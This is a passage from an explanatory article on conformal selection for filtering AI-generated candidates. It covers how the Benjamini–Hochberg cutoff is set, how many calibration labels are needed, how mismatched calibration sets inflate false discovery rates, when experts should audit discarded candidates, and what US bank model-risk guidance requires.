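where n is the size of the whole calibration set, good and bad. A small p-value means that bad candidates rarely score this high.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, a standard 1995 method for testing many hypotheses at once, then sets the cutoff. With m new candidates and a chosen rate q, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k/m, and selects the k candidates with the smallest p-values.

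Suppose there are 999 calibration candidates, 2,000 new ones and a target false share of 10%, and 100 of the new candidates outscore all but four of the bad calibration candidates. Those 100 have p-values of at most 5/1,000, or 0.005. The limit for k = 100 is 0.1 × 100/2,000, also 0.005, so the procedure selects at least these 100. The reasoning is much like that for decoys. Bad candidates with scores this high make up about 0.5% of the calibration set, so the new pool should contain about ten of them, or about 10% of the 100.

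Picking candidates that a model is "90% confident" about doesn't ensure that 90% of the picks are right. Jin and Candès tried this on an HIV data set in which 3% of the molecules were active, using predictions with a valid 90% guarantee. About 80% of the picks were false, and at 99% confidence more than 35% still were. The predictions were right 90% of the time across all molecules, but the errors were concentrated among the few that looked promising.

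Conformal selection guarantees that the expected false share is at most q, even if the scoring model is poor. A poor model will usually produce a short or empty list. The main condition is *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the calibration candidates and the new ones should be like a random split of a single pool. The success criterion also has to be independent of the calibration data, which is another reason to fix it first.

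Recent work relaxes some of the limits. The guarantee covers the average false share over many lists, while *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual false share in a single list at every possible cutoff. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) lets people choose the error level after seeing the candidates. *ACS* (2025) develops an interactive version in which a scientist can adapt the model and use new labels along the way. When developers try several filters and keep the best one, choosing between models on the same data can break the ordinary guarantee. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) describes this problem and offers a method that permits such a choice.

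### How many labels does it take?

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the shortest non-empty list the procedure can return has about m/(q × (n + 1)) candidates. Suppose the experts in the running example used all 500 reviews on a random calibration sample. With a target of 10%, the shortest list from the other 9,500 candidates would have 190, but only about 95 of the 9,500 are good. At least half of any non-empty list would be wrong, so to keep the average false share at 10%, the procedure would have to return nothing at least four times out of five.

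Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, calculates how much calibration data is needed for a close variant that compares candidates only with the bad part of the calibration set. At a base rate of 1% and a target of 10%, the variant needs at least 900 bad calibration candidates to have a chance of finding nearly all the good candidates in a large pool, even if the score separates good from bad perfectly.

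Fewer labels are needed when good candidates are common. At a base rate of 10%, the remaining pool would contain about 950 good candidates, so a minimum list of 190 would be easy to reach. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) applied the method to a language model's answers to multiple-choice medical questions and found that a small calibration set was enough, although larger ones gave steadier results.

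### When the calibration set doesn't match

Exchangeability is hard to achieve with a generator-filter, because people usually have labels for old candidates and want to select among new ones. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, measured the effect of violating it by changing only the calibration set, with the same model and the same new molecules. The task was to find molecules that dissolve well in fat, with a target false discovery rate of 20%. When the calibration molecules had the same chemical skeletons as the training data, the actual rate was 30.3%. When they had unfamiliar skeletons, like the molecules under selection, it was 16.5%. The second calibration set required 428 labelled molecules of the unfamiliar kind, which a team exploring new chemistry lacks.

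The X-ray study used the same kind of p-value to flag generated images, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of genuine ones. The test flagged 4.8% of genuine images from the collection used for calibration, but 59.4% of genuine images from another collection.

The share of bad candidates can also differ between the calibration set and the new pool. Choi shows that if this share is p in the calibration set and r in the pool, and the target false discovery rate is q, the standard method's actual rate can approach r × q/p when p is larger than q. With 20% bad candidates in the calibration set, 80% in the pool and a target of 10%, the rate can approach 40%. In a test with those shares, on molecules selected for solubility in water, it was 38.95%.

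A reviewed shortlist can be a misleading calibration set, even though its labels already exist, because it can contain a much higher share of good candidates than the pool. Suppose someone used Anthropic's 6,376 reviewed vulnerability reports, of which 367 were not confirmed, to select from a new pool with a 10% target. Every new candidate, however low its score, would have a p-value of at most 368/6,377, or 5.8%. That is below 10%, so the procedure would accept the entire pool, even if every candidate in it were bad.

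A calibration set chosen by the filter may also lack the bad candidates that do the most harm. If chemists calibrate on molecules that passed inspection, the set will contain few docking artifacts, while the new pool may have many among its top scores. Choi constructs an extreme case with 999 bad calibration candidates and a pool of 2,000, 80% of them bad. If 1.5% of the pool's bad candidates (about 24) outscore everything in the calibration set, the false discovery rate is at least 82%, against a target of 10%, because the procedure needs only 20 such candidates to produce a list.

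The mismatch can also work the other way. In the solubility test, Choi biased the choice of bad calibration molecules towards one end of a chemical scale and then the other. The variant that uses only bad calibration candidates had a false discovery rate of 20.6% in one case and 0.03% in the other, but in the second case it found only 0.06% of the soluble molecules. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) treats this loss of exchangeability after selection as a central difficulty, and *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) works out which earlier cases remain comparable with a selected one. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) deals with wrong calibration labels, which matters when the labels come from hurried reviewers.

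The most dependable remedy is to label a random sample of the pool. In the solubility test, 500 such labels reduced the false discovery rate to 7.7%, but the method found only 14.7% of the soluble molecules. With 100 labels, it found 6.9%. The invalid calibration had found 71.9%, so a team that switches to the valid one will get a much shorter list and may be tempted to switch back.

The stratified audit can't simply serve as this sample, because it deliberately oversamples shortlisted candidates. A team that wants both has to draw a separate random sample or correct for the unequal sampling.

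### Is this a good use of experts?

One objection to reviewing discards is that experts are scarce and most discards are bad. In the division above, 200 of the 500 reviews go to discards, so the experts find 26 good candidates instead of 42. The other 16 are still on the shortlist and can be found later, which would take about 96 hours at the earlier rate of six hours per good candidate.

The loss from the audit is also this large only if the filter is good. With the much worse filter, 9.1% of the discards are good, compared with 8.3% of the shortlist, so experts would find slightly more good candidates by auditing the discards than by spending the same time on the shortlist.

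The objection is stronger when a team repeats the full audit for every batch. If neither the generator nor the filter has changed, auditors learn about as much from 20 random discards in each of ten batches as from 200 in one. The count should restart when the team changes the model, the prompt or the kind of problem, or retrains the filter on its own shortlists.

Lighter checks are enough when a quick and decisive test follows. Nobody needs an expert's opinion on whether a program will crash if they can run it and see. Similarly, a mathematician who wants a single proof of a theorem can run Lean, read the formal statement, and ignore the candidates the AI discarded. Someone who wants to know whether a program is safe to release needs to check the discarded candidates too, because they may include real flaws.

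Whether a shortlist needs another check also depends on how much harm a false pick does. Basu and Chakraborty propose a score that, when the system gives a verdict on every candidate, equals recall minus λ times the false share of the list. The weight λ is the harm from a false pick relative to the value of a hit. For the running example's shortlist, the score is 0.9 − λ × 0.917. If λ is 0.1, as it might be for ideas that a person can dismiss in a minute, the score is 0.81 and the shortlist is useful as it stands. If λ is 1, the score is slightly below zero, so an empty list would be better. In that case, the shortlist needs a second filter or a confirming test before anyone acts on it.

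Having the system drop the candidates with the most uncertain predictions takes fewer resources than any of these checks, but it may not help. When Srivastava and Kassetty removed the most uncertain 20% of molecules and then picked the top scorers, precision fell from 61.5% to 59.1%.

### What existing rules require

American bank regulators have long asked for independent checks on the models that banks use to price loans or estimate losses. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced its 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

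The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge" by experts who have enough knowledge to criticize a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get it changed. It also describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's output with what later happened. Banks should also consider risk across models, including shared data, assumptions or methods that could make several models fail together.

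The guidance sets no enforceable standards and states that ignoring it won't lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. It mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it ties the rigor of validation to a model's importance, which supports lighter checks for minor uses. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it doesn't cover a language model that writes and filters its own candidates. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, says that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

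The OCC has since addressed them in a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026), which calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following an executive order published in October. It suggests that controls could increase with the harm a failure would do, and that uses with more serious consequences "may warrant" more independent validation. Risk depends on what the system is allowed to do, not on how sophisticated it is, so a simple agent that can make payments may need more checking than an advanced model that drafts internal documents. The wording leaves examiners a lot of discretion and does not require this validation.

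Courts can be more specific about what the parties must sample, as with the elusion test in the neck-fan dispute, but the agreement in that case bound only two companies. Under a stricter protocol, someone from outside Deal Genius would have judged the documents without knowing which ones the search had rejected.
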